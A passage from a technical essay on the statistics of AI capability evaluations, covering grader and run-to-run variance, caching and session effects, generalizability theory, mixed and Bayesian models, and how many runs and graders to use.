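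Anand therefore relies mainly on the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between two systems that the test can distinguish. This measure doesn't include the variance between systems, and its uncertainty is about 7% of its value, compared with more than 100% for that variance. An evaluator comparing one checkpoint with a threshold doesn't even need a second system. If the checkpoint scores 8 points below the threshold with a standard error of 3 points, the evaluator can interpret the result from those two numbers without knowing how other models scored.

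### Whose variation is it?

One could object that run-to-run variation is a property of the model and should not count as measurement error, just as a ring being out of round is not an error in the micrometer. The Princeton researchers treat consistency as a property of the AI agent. They recommend running each task several times (they use five) and reporting the variance per task, because failures are easier for developers to target and fix when they always occur on the same tasks than when they are scattered.

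I think the objection is right about where the variation comes from but wrong if it means leaving it out of the standard error.

 

An inspector who measures an out-of-round ring at one random point is still unsure of its average diameter, and an evaluator who has seen only a few runs is similarly unsure of the checkpoint's average score. Run-to-run variation therefore belongs in the standard error, but it shouldn't count against the graders. A better rubric won't reduce this variation, and neither will more runs, although more runs will reduce the uncertainty of the average.

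For misuse, the variation can matter as much as the average, because someone who can recognise a good answer only needs one. A model that succeeds on a task in 20% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

### Pass or fail

The score model adds up its terms, which works for marks out of 100 but not very well for passes and failures, since a lenient grader cannot raise a pass rate of 95% by ten points. Ba and colleagues avoid this problem by working with log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that a judge prefers the first of two answers. In their model, the log-odds are the sum of the item's effect on the judge, the judge's general tendency, the effect of the judging conditions, the judge's own reaction to those conditions, and noise. Extra leniency that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to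 73%, but one of 95% only to 98%.

The additive model still gives a valid standard error for an average of passes and failures, because the formula for the variance of an average doesn't require normally distributed scores. However, the estimated variance components apply less well to other evaluations, because the run variance changes with the checkpoint's chance of passing.

### What is easier than in a factory

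A file of weights is the same after a million runs, whereas micrometers wear, rings get scratched, and inspectors get tired and remember earlier readings. It is also practical to grade one answer 50 times. A language-model grader has no access to its previous marks unless the software supplies them, and another team can mark the same transcripts years later with a better grader. The Princeton researchers support releasing transcripts partly to allow such reanalysis. They used a language model to check stored customer-service transcripts for broken rules and found that the most common violation was wrong charges and refunds, which accuracy scores alone would have missed.

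These advantages are greatest for a developer who holds the weights. Outside testers usually request a model by name through a company's servers and have to trust that each request reaches the same checkpoint.

### What can change without notice

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested whether a language model would rank ten candidate solutions to arithmetic problems the same way when a request was repeated. They sent 100 requests, then sent byte-identical copies a day later. Only 78 of the rankings matched, although none of the recorded metadata had changed. On four providers, the median agreement between two batches on the same day ranged from 74% to 88%. One of the four returned a constant deployment identifier, and its agreement was still only 88%.

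Server load is a plausible cause, because servers process requests in batches and the size of a batch can alter how the arithmetic is rounded. Zhu and Zhang also ran an open-weight model on their own server, with software meant to give the same result at any batch size. Disagreement between repeats was 1.3% while the server was quiet and 10.8% with eight other streams of requests running. This shows that load can produce instability of the size they saw on commercial servers, but it doesn't establish that load was the cause there. Requiring all ten places to match exactly is also a strict criterion. In the original 100 repeats, the top choice agreed 95% of the time and the order of any two candidates agreed 98.6% of the time, and an average score over many items should be steadier than a full ranking.

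The software around the model can matter more. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general benchmark in which an agent works in a small virtual computer called a container. Anthropic changed only the memory and processing power available to the container. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest limits. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the main effect of extra resources was to prevent crashes, and the scores stayed within noise. Beyond that, the test became easier because the agent could try approaches that would otherwise have run out of memory. Cyber evaluations often use similar containers, so the same could happen in them.

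Infrastructure can even change which items a model is tested on. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, OpenAI ran only 477 of a coding benchmark's 500 problems on two of its models because of infrastructure problems. Some changes don't affect the score, though. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of 68% on World Class Bio both with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents.

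### When a cache hides the noise

Caching stores the reply to a request and returns the copy when the same request comes again. This saves money but ruins a repeatability study. Anand had nine judges mark each answer three times, but at first 99.8% of the repeat cells returned a byte-identical cached response, so the estimate of regrade noise was zero. Anand found the fault because the log included an identifier for every response.

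In the sixty-mark study, a cache would have copied each grader's first mark into the second column. The estimated regrade variance would fall from 4 to 0, but the noise in the first marks would still be there. The analysis would count that noise as interaction, raising the interaction estimate from 9 to 13 on average. The total measurement variance would stay at 29, but all of it would appear to be disagreement between graders. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that marking each transcript several times removes none of the error.

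If a cache between the evaluator and the checkpoint returns a stored response each time, ten runs are just one run copied ten times. The measured variance within each item is then zero, and so is the standard error for the fixed set of items. Identical text alone doesn't prove that responses were cached, since separate runs will often produce the same short verdict, such as "pass". A repeated response identifier is much better evidence.

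Some of Anand's judges also dropped out of the panel without any error message, although the stated design still included them. These were reasoning models that returned empty replies because their token limit left room for a score but not for the reasoning before it.

### Session effects

The standard errors so far assume that runs are independent. Suppose instead that something about a particular evening, such as heavy server load, lowers the score on every item by a little. The score model then needs another term, a session effect, which is the same for every item and run in that session. For a fixed set of n items with K runs each, spread evenly over M sessions, the standard error becomes:

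√(V(session) / M + W / nK)

where W is the run-to-run variance within an item, as before. The number of items does not appear under V(session), so adding items cannot reduce that part.

Suppose the earlier test, with 96 items, ten runs and a standard error of 1.1 points, also has a session effect with a standard deviation of 2 points. If all ten runs take place in one session, the true standard error is 2.3 points. Using ten times as many items would reduce it only to 2.0, while doing one run in each of ten sessions would reduce it to 1.3 with no extra runs. An evaluator who did all ten runs in one session could not detect the problem from the scores, because the runs share the same shift and the standard error estimated from their spread would still be 1.1 points. JMP's example of measuring a part twice a day on five days guards against the same problem.

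Evidence that such effects exist is mixed. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 4 points out of 100. The rhythms would account for only 2% or 3% of the variance among individual answers, which is easy to overlook, but asking more questions in the same hour doesn't reduce their effect. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers save computing power at busy times, though they could not observe the servers. Because they used a single task, they also could not tell whether scores on different tasks rise and fall together. If each task has its own rhythm, a test with many items would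 average much of this variation away.

*GardenBench* (2026) tracked many models on the same tasks for two weeks in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 stayed close to its average, while two DeepSeek models varied a good deal from day to day, though ordinary run-to-run variation could explain some of that. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), GPT-4.1 responded faster at the weekend, but its average results were fairly stable over five days. Zhu and Zhang found almost the same agreement between batches on different days (80.0%) as on the same day (80.5%). Five more days gave a similar result, although one of them was less stable than the others. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day but has not measured the effect.

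None of this establishes a large session effect for dangerous-capability tests. But spreading runs over several days takes little extra effort, and Anthropic recommends it for public coding benchmarks. If a hosted grader marks one checkpoint's transcripts on Monday and another's on Thursday, any change in the grader will look like a difference between the checkpoints, so it is also safer to mix the two sets of transcripts and mark them in random order.

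### When results carry over to another checkpoint

Developers rarely test only one checkpoint. SecureBio had access to several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol during its assessment and published results for the one that represented the launch candidate and for its "railfree" (helpful-only) version. Repeating a full study for each checkpoint would be expensive, and some variance components are more likely than others to carry over between checkpoints.

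Regrade noise depends mostly on the grader, the rubric and the kind of answer. If the grader and rubric stay the same and the new checkpoint writes answers of similar length, style and quality, the old estimate of regrade noise is a reasonable starting point. An old estimate of a grader's leniency is less safe to reuse, because a grader may score one model's answers more leniently than another's. Anand found that with a generic scoring rubric, this system-by-judge variance was similar in size to the real variance between systems.

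Run-to-run variation depends on the checkpoint, so it needs to be measured for each one. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that this variation falls as models become more capable, using MT-Bench, a general chat benchmark. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models and warn that more capable ones are not necessarily more consistent. They measured how agents performed on tasks rather than how chat answers were scored, which may explain the difference. On pass/fail items, variance can rise as a checkpoint becomes more capable, and therefore more worrying, because variance is largest when the chance of passing is 50%. For example, if that chance rises from 10% to 50%, the run variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

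Helpful-only versions can differ even more. The launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol refused SecureBio's test on evading DNA-synthesis screening, while the railfree version succeeded on the large majority of attempts. The steady zeros from refusals can't be used to estimate how much scores will vary for a version that attempts the test. The graders may also have had no practice marking the content that the launch candidate refused to write.

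| What changes | What an evaluator can provisionally reuse | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint with similar answers | Regrade noise, differences between graders | Item and run variance |
| Helpful-only version | Regrade noise, if the answers are of a similar kind | Item and run variance, grading of newly answered items |
| Retrained or much stronger model | The study design | All components |
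| New grader, grader version or rubric | The stored transcripts | All grader terms and regrade noise |
| New serving or agent software | Regrade noise, if the answers look similar | Item, run and session variance |

The check on run variance can be small. Thirty items with five runs each give 120 degrees of freedom, four times as many as the sixty marks gave for repeatability. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their study's requests would have shown that they could not meet their stability requirements. To check the graders, an evaluator can slip some of the old checkpoint's transcripts in among the new ones. If the marks on the old transcripts differ from last time by more than regrade noise would explain, the grading has changed and the earlier grader estimates no longer apply.

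## Estimating the components and planning an evaluation

An evaluator who has measured the variance components in a small pilot can calculate how precise a larger evaluation would be before running it. The method, generalizability theory, comes from education, where an exam mark depends partly on which questions came up and who graded the answers. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it in the 1960s and set it out in full in a 1972 book. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025) traces the method to classical test theory, which treats all error as a single quantity, and to analysis of variance, which gauge studies also use.

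A generalizability study estimates how much each source of variation contributes to the variance of a single mark. A design study, which educational researchers also call a decision study, then uses those estimates to predict the error of an average over any number of items, runs and graders. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) does both for a test of STEM teachers' knowledge, with five items and three human raters. On one scale the variance between single items was 0.315, so averaging over five items cuts it to 0.063. On another scale the raters differed so little that using more than two barely improved reliability. Other tests can give the opposite result, particularly when language models do the grading, so it is risky to use another test's components instead of running a pilot. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments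 Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies generalizability theory to human and language-model raters of a Chinese exam.

### A pilot with 270 marks

In an invented pilot, a checkpoint answers 30 items three times each, and three graders each mark all 90 answers once, as a pass (1) or a fail (0). This is a crossed design with several runs, so it can estimate all five variances in the score model. The analysis works as it did for the sixty marks, with one more row:

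| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 29 | 1.15 | 9V(item) + 3V(run) + 3V(item-by-grader) + V(remainder) |
| Runs within items | 60 | 0.22 | 3V(run) + V(remainder) |
| Graders | 2 | 0.184 | 90V(grader) + 3V(item-by-grader) + V(remainder) |
| Item-by-grader | 58 | 0.04 | 3V(item-by-grader) + V(remainder) |
| Remainder | 120 | 0.01 | V(remainder) |

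Subtraction then gives the components:

- V(remainder) = 0.01
- V(item-by-grader) = (0.04 − 0.01) / 3 = 0.01
- V(run) = (0.22 − 0.01) / 3 = 0.07
- V(grader) = (0.184 − 0.04) / 90 = 0.0016
- V(item) = (1.15 − 0.22 − 0.04 + 0.01) / 9 = 0.10

The item line is the only complicated one. Run variation and the item-by-grader interaction both make items look more different than they are, so the formula subtracts the mean square for each. Both mean squares include the remainder, so the formula adds it back once to avoid subtracting it twice.

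The grader component is the largest source of error in the average score, even though it is less than 1% of the total variance of a single mark. Its square root, the standard deviation of leniency across graders, is 4 percentage points.

### Predicting the error of other designs

For I items, R runs per item and G graders who each mark every answer once, the variance of the average score is:

Var(mean) = V(item) / I + V(run) / (IR) + V(grader) / G + V(item-by-grader) / (IG) + V(remainder) / (IRG)

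The formula divides each component by the number of separate draws in the average. If one grader marks ten runs on each of a hundred items, the average contains a thousand draws of run variation but only one draw of grader leniency. For a score on a fixed set of items, the first term drops out.

Suppose the full evaluation has 100 items. The pilot's components predict these standard errors, in percentage points:

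| Runs per item | Graders | Answers | Marks | Standard error, these 100 items | Standard error, items like these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 400 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

For the fixed set, going from one grader to four reduces the standard error more than going from one run to ten, and it takes fewer marks. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error with one grader would still be 4.1 points.

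An evaluator who did ten runs with one grader would not see grader variation in the scores. The spread between runs contains only run variation and the remainder, so the standard error calculated from it would be √((0.07 + 0.01) / 1,000), or 0.9 points, rather than the 4.2 points the design formula gives.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that confidence intervals that leave out such terms can become less reliable as the sample grows. Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on which of two models answered better. Intervals built from one judge and one prompt were reasonable with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, the nominal 95% intervals contained the right value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one configuration's answer. Messing also points out that OpenAI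 resamples only the attempts at each problem in its system cards, and that OpenAI warns this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

### Spending marks and runs well

The table assumes that every grader marks every answer, which is the right design for the pilot but often wastes marks in the main evaluation. If four graders each mark 25 of the 100 answers, the predicted standard error is 3.6 points instead of 5.0, with the same 100 marks. With 400 marks, the evaluator could collect four runs per item and give each run to a different grader, reducing the standard error to 2.5. Having all four graders mark a single run of each item also takes 400 marks but gives 3.4, because marking the same answer again provides no information about how the model's answers vary between runs.

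*CyclicJudge* proves a version of this result. For a fixed number of judge calls, having the judges take turns, each marking a new answer, is at least as good as having all of them mark each answer or picking one at random each time. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, with five calls per question, rotation reduced the variance of the score by about 27% to 40% compared with random picks. The evaluator should shuffle the items before assigning judges, so that one judge doesn't get all the hard ones.

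The proof includes only the cost of grading. In a cyber evaluation where an agent works for hours, running the agent may cost far more than grading the transcript. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) notes that a single task in some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. At those prices, it makes sense to have every grader mark every transcript.

Messing compared 360 possible designs for AILuminate, a safety benchmark that tests whether models give harmful responses, not whether they have dangerous capabilities. Judges were the main source of error. Moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each cut the predicted standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would have cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. For MMLU, a general multiple-choice test that needs no judge, the best use of the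 budget was to sample more questions first and then vary the prompt. Repeating each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the planned design on the same budget.

The pilot for MMLU had just 30 items. In Messing's simulations, the design study identified the most useful change every time under the default assumptions, and violating four of the assumptions biased the results by at most 9%. A small pilot can therefore be good enough to choose between designs, but with few graders it often can't be used to estimate the final standard error reliably.

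### Two checkpoints, or one checkpoint and a threshold

If a grader scores every checkpoint four points too high, the difference between two checkpoints doesn't change. In generalizability theory, the error in such comparisons is called relative error. Absolute error is the error in the level of a score, and it includes those four points. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a judge who awards fours and fives where another awards twos and threes, although both rank the models identically. Their disagreement adds to absolute error but not to relative error.

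Suppose two checkpoints each do ten runs on the 100 items. If a different grader marks each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 × 4.2, or 6.0 points. If the same grader marks both, the leniency term cancels and the standard error falls to 1.9 points. It falls further if the grader is harsh on the same items for both checkpoints.

Grader leniency does not cancel when a score is compared with a fixed threshold such as 50%, because the threshold did not come from a grader. The standard error for one checkpoint under one grader therefore stays at 4.2. Much of the leniency does cancel if the threshold comes from answers marked by the same graders, such as when they mark both the model and the human experts whose average score sets the threshold.

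The cancellation also requires each grader to be equally generous to both checkpoints, which a pilot with one checkpoint cannot test. If half of the 0.0016 grader variance came from graders favouring one checkpoint's answers, the standard error of the difference under one shared grader would be 4.4 points instead of 1.9.

More items do not reduce favouritism either, which puts a ceiling on how reliably one judge can rank systems. Educational researchers measure that reliability with the generalizability coefficient:

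generalizability coefficient = V(systems) / (V(systems) + relative error variance)

Replacing relative error with absolute error in the generalizability coefficient gives the index of dependability. In a worked example from NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of slides for exam designers, the real differences have a variance of 0.25, relative error is 0.09 and absolute error is 0.12. The generalizability coefficient is therefore 0.74 and the index of dependability is 0.68.

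Anand shows that with one judge, adding items can raise the first coefficient only to V(systems) / (V(systems) + V(system-by-judge)). Under MT-Bench's own scoring rules, reaching 0.75 required either two judges with 30 items or one judge with 77 items, and one judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items. Like the gauge percentages, both coefficients are of little use for a single checkpoint, but favouritism still matters in that case because it is part of the absolute error.

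### Incomplete data and pass/fail marks

Subtracting mean squares works well when every grader has marked every answer. Real data have gaps, because an expert runs out of time or a run crashes. Most analysts then use restricted maximum likelihood (REML).

Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the component values that would make the observed scores most probable. Its variance estimates are too small on average because it treats the estimated mean as if it were the true one. For two scores of 4 and 6, it gives a variance of 1. REML uses only the differences between scores, which don't depend on the mean, and gives a variance of 2. When the data are complete and no estimate would be negative, REML gives the same answers as subtraction.

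Messing fits such models with lme4, a package for the statistical language R. In its notation, the score model in the pilot would be:

score ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | item:run) + (1 | grader) + (1 | item:grader)

Each bracket specifies one variance component, and the remainder is the variance left over. The software may warn of a singular fit, which usually means that it has estimated a component as zero. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), for example, estimated the variance between scenarios as zero in one of two tasks.

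For marks of 0 and 1, a logistic mixed model adds up the effects on the log-odds scale, as Ba and colleagues do for their panels of judges:

log(p / (1 − p)) = mean + item + transcript + grader + item-by-grader

Here p is the chance that this grader passes this transcript. The transcript term is necessary when several graders mark the same transcript, because their verdicts are correlated. With one mark per run, an evaluator can leave the term out, because the p(1 − p) variance of a pass/fail mark already accounts for the differences between runs.

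Components differ between the log-odds (logit) scale and the probability scale because the same increase in leniency moves a pass rate of 50% much further than one of 95%. If leniency has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logit scale, the grader component on the probability scale is roughly 20 times as large at a pass rate of 50% as at 95%.

The logit scale is therefore better for carrying a grader estimate from a weak checkpoint to a stronger one, provided the grader's leniency is constant on that scale. But thresholds are usually in percentages, so the evaluator has to convert back, and should convert each item before averaging. If a model's log-odds are 0 on one item and 4 on another, its pass rates are 50% and 98%, which average 74%. Averaging the log-odds first and then converting gives 88%.

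The shares of variance can also change with the scale. In Messing's MMLU data, switching from the probability scale to the logit scale raised the prompts' share of the variance of the average score from 2.7% to 6.1%, while the items' share went from about 72% to 71%.

### What NIST demonstrated

NIST's statistical report, AI 800-3, is the largest demonstration so far of logistic mixed models on AI benchmarks. In it, Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three general benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages).

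They compared three ways of calculating a confidence interval. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This interval is much too wide for accuracy on the fixed questions, because it counts differences in difficulty as error. It is valid for accuracy on questions of that kind in general, but less precise than averaging several runs per question. The mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for general accuracy, and its point estimates were similar to those of the other methods. Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in accuracy on the fixed questions but not in general accuracy.

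The mixed model also estimates how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Experts' difficulty ratings are also worth checking in a dangerous-capability test, because the step an expert considers hard may not be the hard one for a language model.

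NIST says that the narrower intervals require additional assumptions, and that its favourable results hold when the model is well specified. The usual assumption is that item difficulties follow a normal distribution. In a dangerous-capability test that combines easy background questions with a few deliberate bottlenecks, the difficulties might instead form two clusters, and the intervals would then be too narrow.

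### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian model can have the same terms, but the analyst also specifies a prior, which is a judgement of how plausible each value is before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior, which assigns an updated probability to each range of values. In a hierarchical model, the estimate for each item also depends on data from other items in its domain, or the estimate for each domain on data from other domains in the test. If a domain has only a few answers, the model pulls that domain's estimate towards those of the other domains.

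HiBayES is UK AISI's software for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models. Luettgau and colleagues use a threshold of 25% correct to explain why it is useful. Scores of 24.9% and 25.1% fall on opposite sides of the threshold but warrant about the same concern, and a single score doesn't show how likely the true rate is to be above 25%. A posterior distribution can be used to calculate that probability.

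Their first demonstration estimates the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 1,257 answers to coding questions and 6,768 to reasoning questions. Claude scored 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). Averaging all the answers gives about 78% overall, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model's overall estimate is midway between the two domain scores. A second demonstration compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks and finds the same two differences as ordinary t-tests.

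These examples show that the software gives sensible answers, but not that it is needed. Averaging the two domain scores would also have given an overall figure in the middle. Luettgau and colleagues partly concede this, although they doubt that averaging would give a reliable standard error. They claim the main advantage is for small samples, with fewer than about 20 data points per evaluation, which these examples can't test because they use thousands of answers.

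The prior also matters most when samples are small. In the first demonstration, the prior favors values that put the domains within a few tenths of a logit of each other, but thousands of answers outweighed it and the estimates ended up about 1.8 logits apart. With ten answers per domain, the same prior would have pulled the two scores together and hidden much of the gap. Someone using HiBayES on an expensive cyber test should therefore try several priors and report whether the conclusion changes.

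Their rule for declaring two models equivalent also deserves caution. It applies when the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one checkpoint's interval is 38% to 42% and another's, based on very few runs, is 20% to 60%. They would count as equivalent under this rule, although the second could be much more capable. A safer test is to state in advance how large a difference would matter, then calculate the probability that the true difference is smaller.

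### Random graders or a fixed panel?

The standard error of 2.2 points for ten runs and four graders assumes the graders were drawn at random from a larger pool. If the score is instead defined as the average verdict of these four graders, their leniency no longer counts as error. The grader and item-by-grader terms then drop out, and the standard error is 0.9 points.

The same applies to the 0.9 estimated from a single grader's ten runs. It is correct for predicting the score that grader would give if the checkpoint took the test again, but badly wrong for predicting another grader's score.

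The question of whether to treat a grader as fixed or random is older than language-model judges. The Council of Europe's *Generalizability Theory* presents fixed and random as two ways to view any source of variation, and Brennan (2022) discusses the choice between them for a single automated scoring engine.

*CyclicJudge* takes the fixed view. Its target is the average score from a panel of a given size, and the error from choosing K judges out of a panel of N is:

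(variance of the panel's leniency / K) × (N − K) / (N − 1)

With all N judges the error is zero. With two judges from a panel of four, it is two-thirds of what it would be for an unlimited pool.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, also treats judges as fixed. Its five judges differ in leniency by up to 1.10 logits, enough to turn a pass rate of 50% into 75%. The scoring method estimates each judge's leniency and subtracts it, leaving a bias of at most 0.06. An evaluator can then use any of the five judges, but the correction doesn't apply to new ones.

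The best argument for this view is that evaluators pick language-model judges deliberately, from a handful of companies, rather than drawing them at random. Messing treats judges as fixed for that reason. Anand describes the six current judges in the main panel as two families at three levels of capability, which is far from six independent draws. A population of judges is also hard to define. With Anand's own rubric, the ceiling on one judge's reliability for MT-Bench was 0.798 for those six judges and 0.600 for a panel of nine that included an old model and a deliberately weak one. Because the variance among judges depends on which judges could have been in the pool, an evaluator who treats judges as random has to specify that pool.

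But a developer usually wants to know whether the model's advice would work, and the verdict of four particular graders matters only as evidence of that. If another equally qualified panel would have given a score six points higher, the first panel's score was uncertain by at least about six points. Companies also retire language models, so this year's panel may be impossible to reassemble next year. A fixed panel's average still contains any bias that its members share, as *CyclicJudge* acknowledges.

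Messing's approach falls between the two. It models the judges as fixed, but its confidence intervals allow for new ones. When the target is a fixed panel, those intervals are too wide and contain the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

Treating graders as fixed is reasonable when comparing checkpoints marked by the same panel, and it gives much more precise answers. Treating them as random is safer when comparing one checkpoint against an absolute threshold, unless the same panel also marked the answers used to set the threshold. Once the variance components are known, reporting both standard errors requires no extra data.

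### Three graders are very few

The random view has a practical weakness, which is that few evaluations have enough graders to estimate how much graders vary. The pilot had only three, like the sixty-mark study, and the 95% interval for its spread of 4 points is about as wide:

4 × √(2 / 7.38) = 2.1 to 4 × √(2 / 0.051) = 25

The 2 is the degrees of freedom, one less than the number of graders, and the other figures come from the chi-squared distribution. More graders narrow the interval quickly at first:

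| Graders in the pilot | 95% interval for an estimated spread of 4 points |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 to 25 |
| 5 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 to 7.3 |
| 20 | 3.0 to 5.8 |

This calculation assumes the pilot measured each grader's leniency exactly. Allowing for noise in those measurements widens the interval for three graders to about 1 to 28.

This uncertainty carries over into the design study. With ten runs and four graders, the predicted standard error was 2.2 points. The standard error would be 1.4 points if the true spread between graders is 2.1 points, and 12.6 if the true spread is 25. The pilot cannot rule out either value, so the evaluation could be excellent or nearly useless. Adding items or runs to the pilot would hardly reduce this uncertainty, because the number of graders would stay the same.

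A Bayesian model makes the problem of having few graders visible but doesn't solve it. With three graders, the posterior for the spread between them depends heavily on the prior. An evaluator can base the prior on records from earlier tests, which is better than guessing only if the rubrics and graders were similar.

Evaluators can also use Student's t distribution to correct the final score's margin of error when there are few graders. Suppose three graders mark the same transcripts and give averages of 52%, 56% and 60%. The standard deviation of these averages is 4 points, so the grader part of the standard error is 4 / √3, or 2.3 points. The usual multiplier of 1.96 gives a margin of 4.5 points either way, but it is right only if the evaluator knows the true standard deviation. Because the evaluator has estimated it from three values, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 4.30. This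 raises the margin to 9.9 points, before adding anything for run-to-run variation.

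## How much scores change when the model is run again

Run-to-run variation is easier to measure than variation between graders, because an evaluator can usually run the model more than three times. Its size depends heavily on the test. On a set of coding problems, about four-fifths of the results stayed the same over five runs, while on a set of agent tasks only half did.

### Why a second run differs

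The main cause is normally token sampling. The model gives each candidate token a numerical score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature:

probability of a token ∝ exp(score / temperature)

Suppose there are only two candidates, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.3, the probabilities become 79% and 21%, and at zero the software always picks the first.

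Runs can differ even at temperature zero because processors round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. A processor that kept only three significant figures would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but each token's score comes from sums with thousands of terms, and the order of addition can change with the number of requests the server is handling. The difference can be enough to reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

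Rounding matters less at higher temperatures, because the random draws already make the runs diverge. To measure the serving noise, an evaluator can run the model several times at temperature zero.

In long agent tasks, small differences can compound. The agent acts, reads the result and acts again, so an early choice affects everything it sees later. Suppose a network attack has 32 consecutive steps and the agent has the same chance of getting past each one. It will finish 27% of its attempts if that chance is 96%, and 52% if it is 98%. Real agents can back up and retry, so this is only a rough guide. An agent that gets stuck early also never attempts the later steps, so the run doesn't test its skill at them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-IT part of "Cooling Tower", a simulated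 attack on industrial control equipment. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

### Why the variance peaks at 50%

The p(1 − p) formula for the variance of a pass/fail answer comes from two distances. The average score is p, so a pass is 1 − p away from it and a fail is p away. Weighting the squared distances by how often each happens gives:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

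If a model passes an item with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. A model that passes an item 95% or 5% of the time usually gets the same result on each run. The run-to-run variation in a whole test therefore depends on how many of its items have a pass probability near 0.5.

### Coding problems with settled results

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores change between runs on a general coding benchmark. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each model answered every problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, for 15,840 runs in total. LeetCode's own software checked whether each program passed.

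With the detailed prompt, 79.7% of problems had the same result in all five runs, averaged over the models. For individual models the figure ranged from 65% to 95%. These figures slightly overstate how stable the results are, because a problem with a 90% chance of passing will pass all five runs 59% of the time. Zhou and colleagues correct for this when they estimate the run variance.

They then calculate the most that repetition could achieve. With B as the variance between items and W as the average run variance within an item, one run on each of n items gives a squared standard error of (B + W) / n for problems of this kind in general. Unlimited runs remove W and leave B / n. Dividing the first by the second gives the variance ceiling, the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance:

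ceiling = 1 + W / B

The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so repeating runs can narrow the interval by at most a fraction of 1 − 1/√(1 + W/B).

| Model | W | B | Ceiling | Most that repetition can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.064 | 0.090 | 1.71 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.055 | 0.188 | 1.29 | 12% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.011 | 0.218 | 1.05 | 2% |

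Among the 14 models in the pooled results, repeated runs could narrow Gemini 3 Flash's interval the most, and the median model's by up to 14%. Five runs achieve most of the possible narrowing. Zhou and colleagues left two models out of these figures because their settings were inconsistent with the other models'.

The ceiling doesn't apply to a score on these 99 problems alone, because that calculation doesn't include B, so more runs keep reducing the error. For GPT-4.1, the 95% interval after five runs was 4.1 points wide for the 99 problems and 18.2 points wide for problems like them. When the scores were treated as estimates for similar problems too, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking could not be distinguished.

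The 23% limit comes from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. Researchers who study repeated attempts commonly use 0.6 to 1.0, which would probably increase W. LeetCode also had few problems of middling difficulty for these models, and the models wrote each program in a single turn, without tools. The limit barely changed between the two prompts, but both used the same problems and temperature. A smaller problem is that some of W is noise in the judging, because LeetCode fails programs that run too slowly, so identical code can pass once and fail the next time.

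Repetition can still be good value when new items are expensive. Zhou and colleagues show that a fixed budget gives the most precise score when the number of runs per item is

√((W / B) × (cost of an item / cost of a run))

With Zhou and colleagues' typical values, five runs per item are best when an item costs about 88 times as much as a run. A virology question that takes an expert a day to write could easily cost that much more than one chat answer, though the evaluator can spread the cost over every checkpoint tested. For an agent that works for hours, a run may cost more than the item. In either case, they recommend a pilot with two or three runs per item, because one run per item cannot separate W from B.

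### Agent tasks with unsettled results

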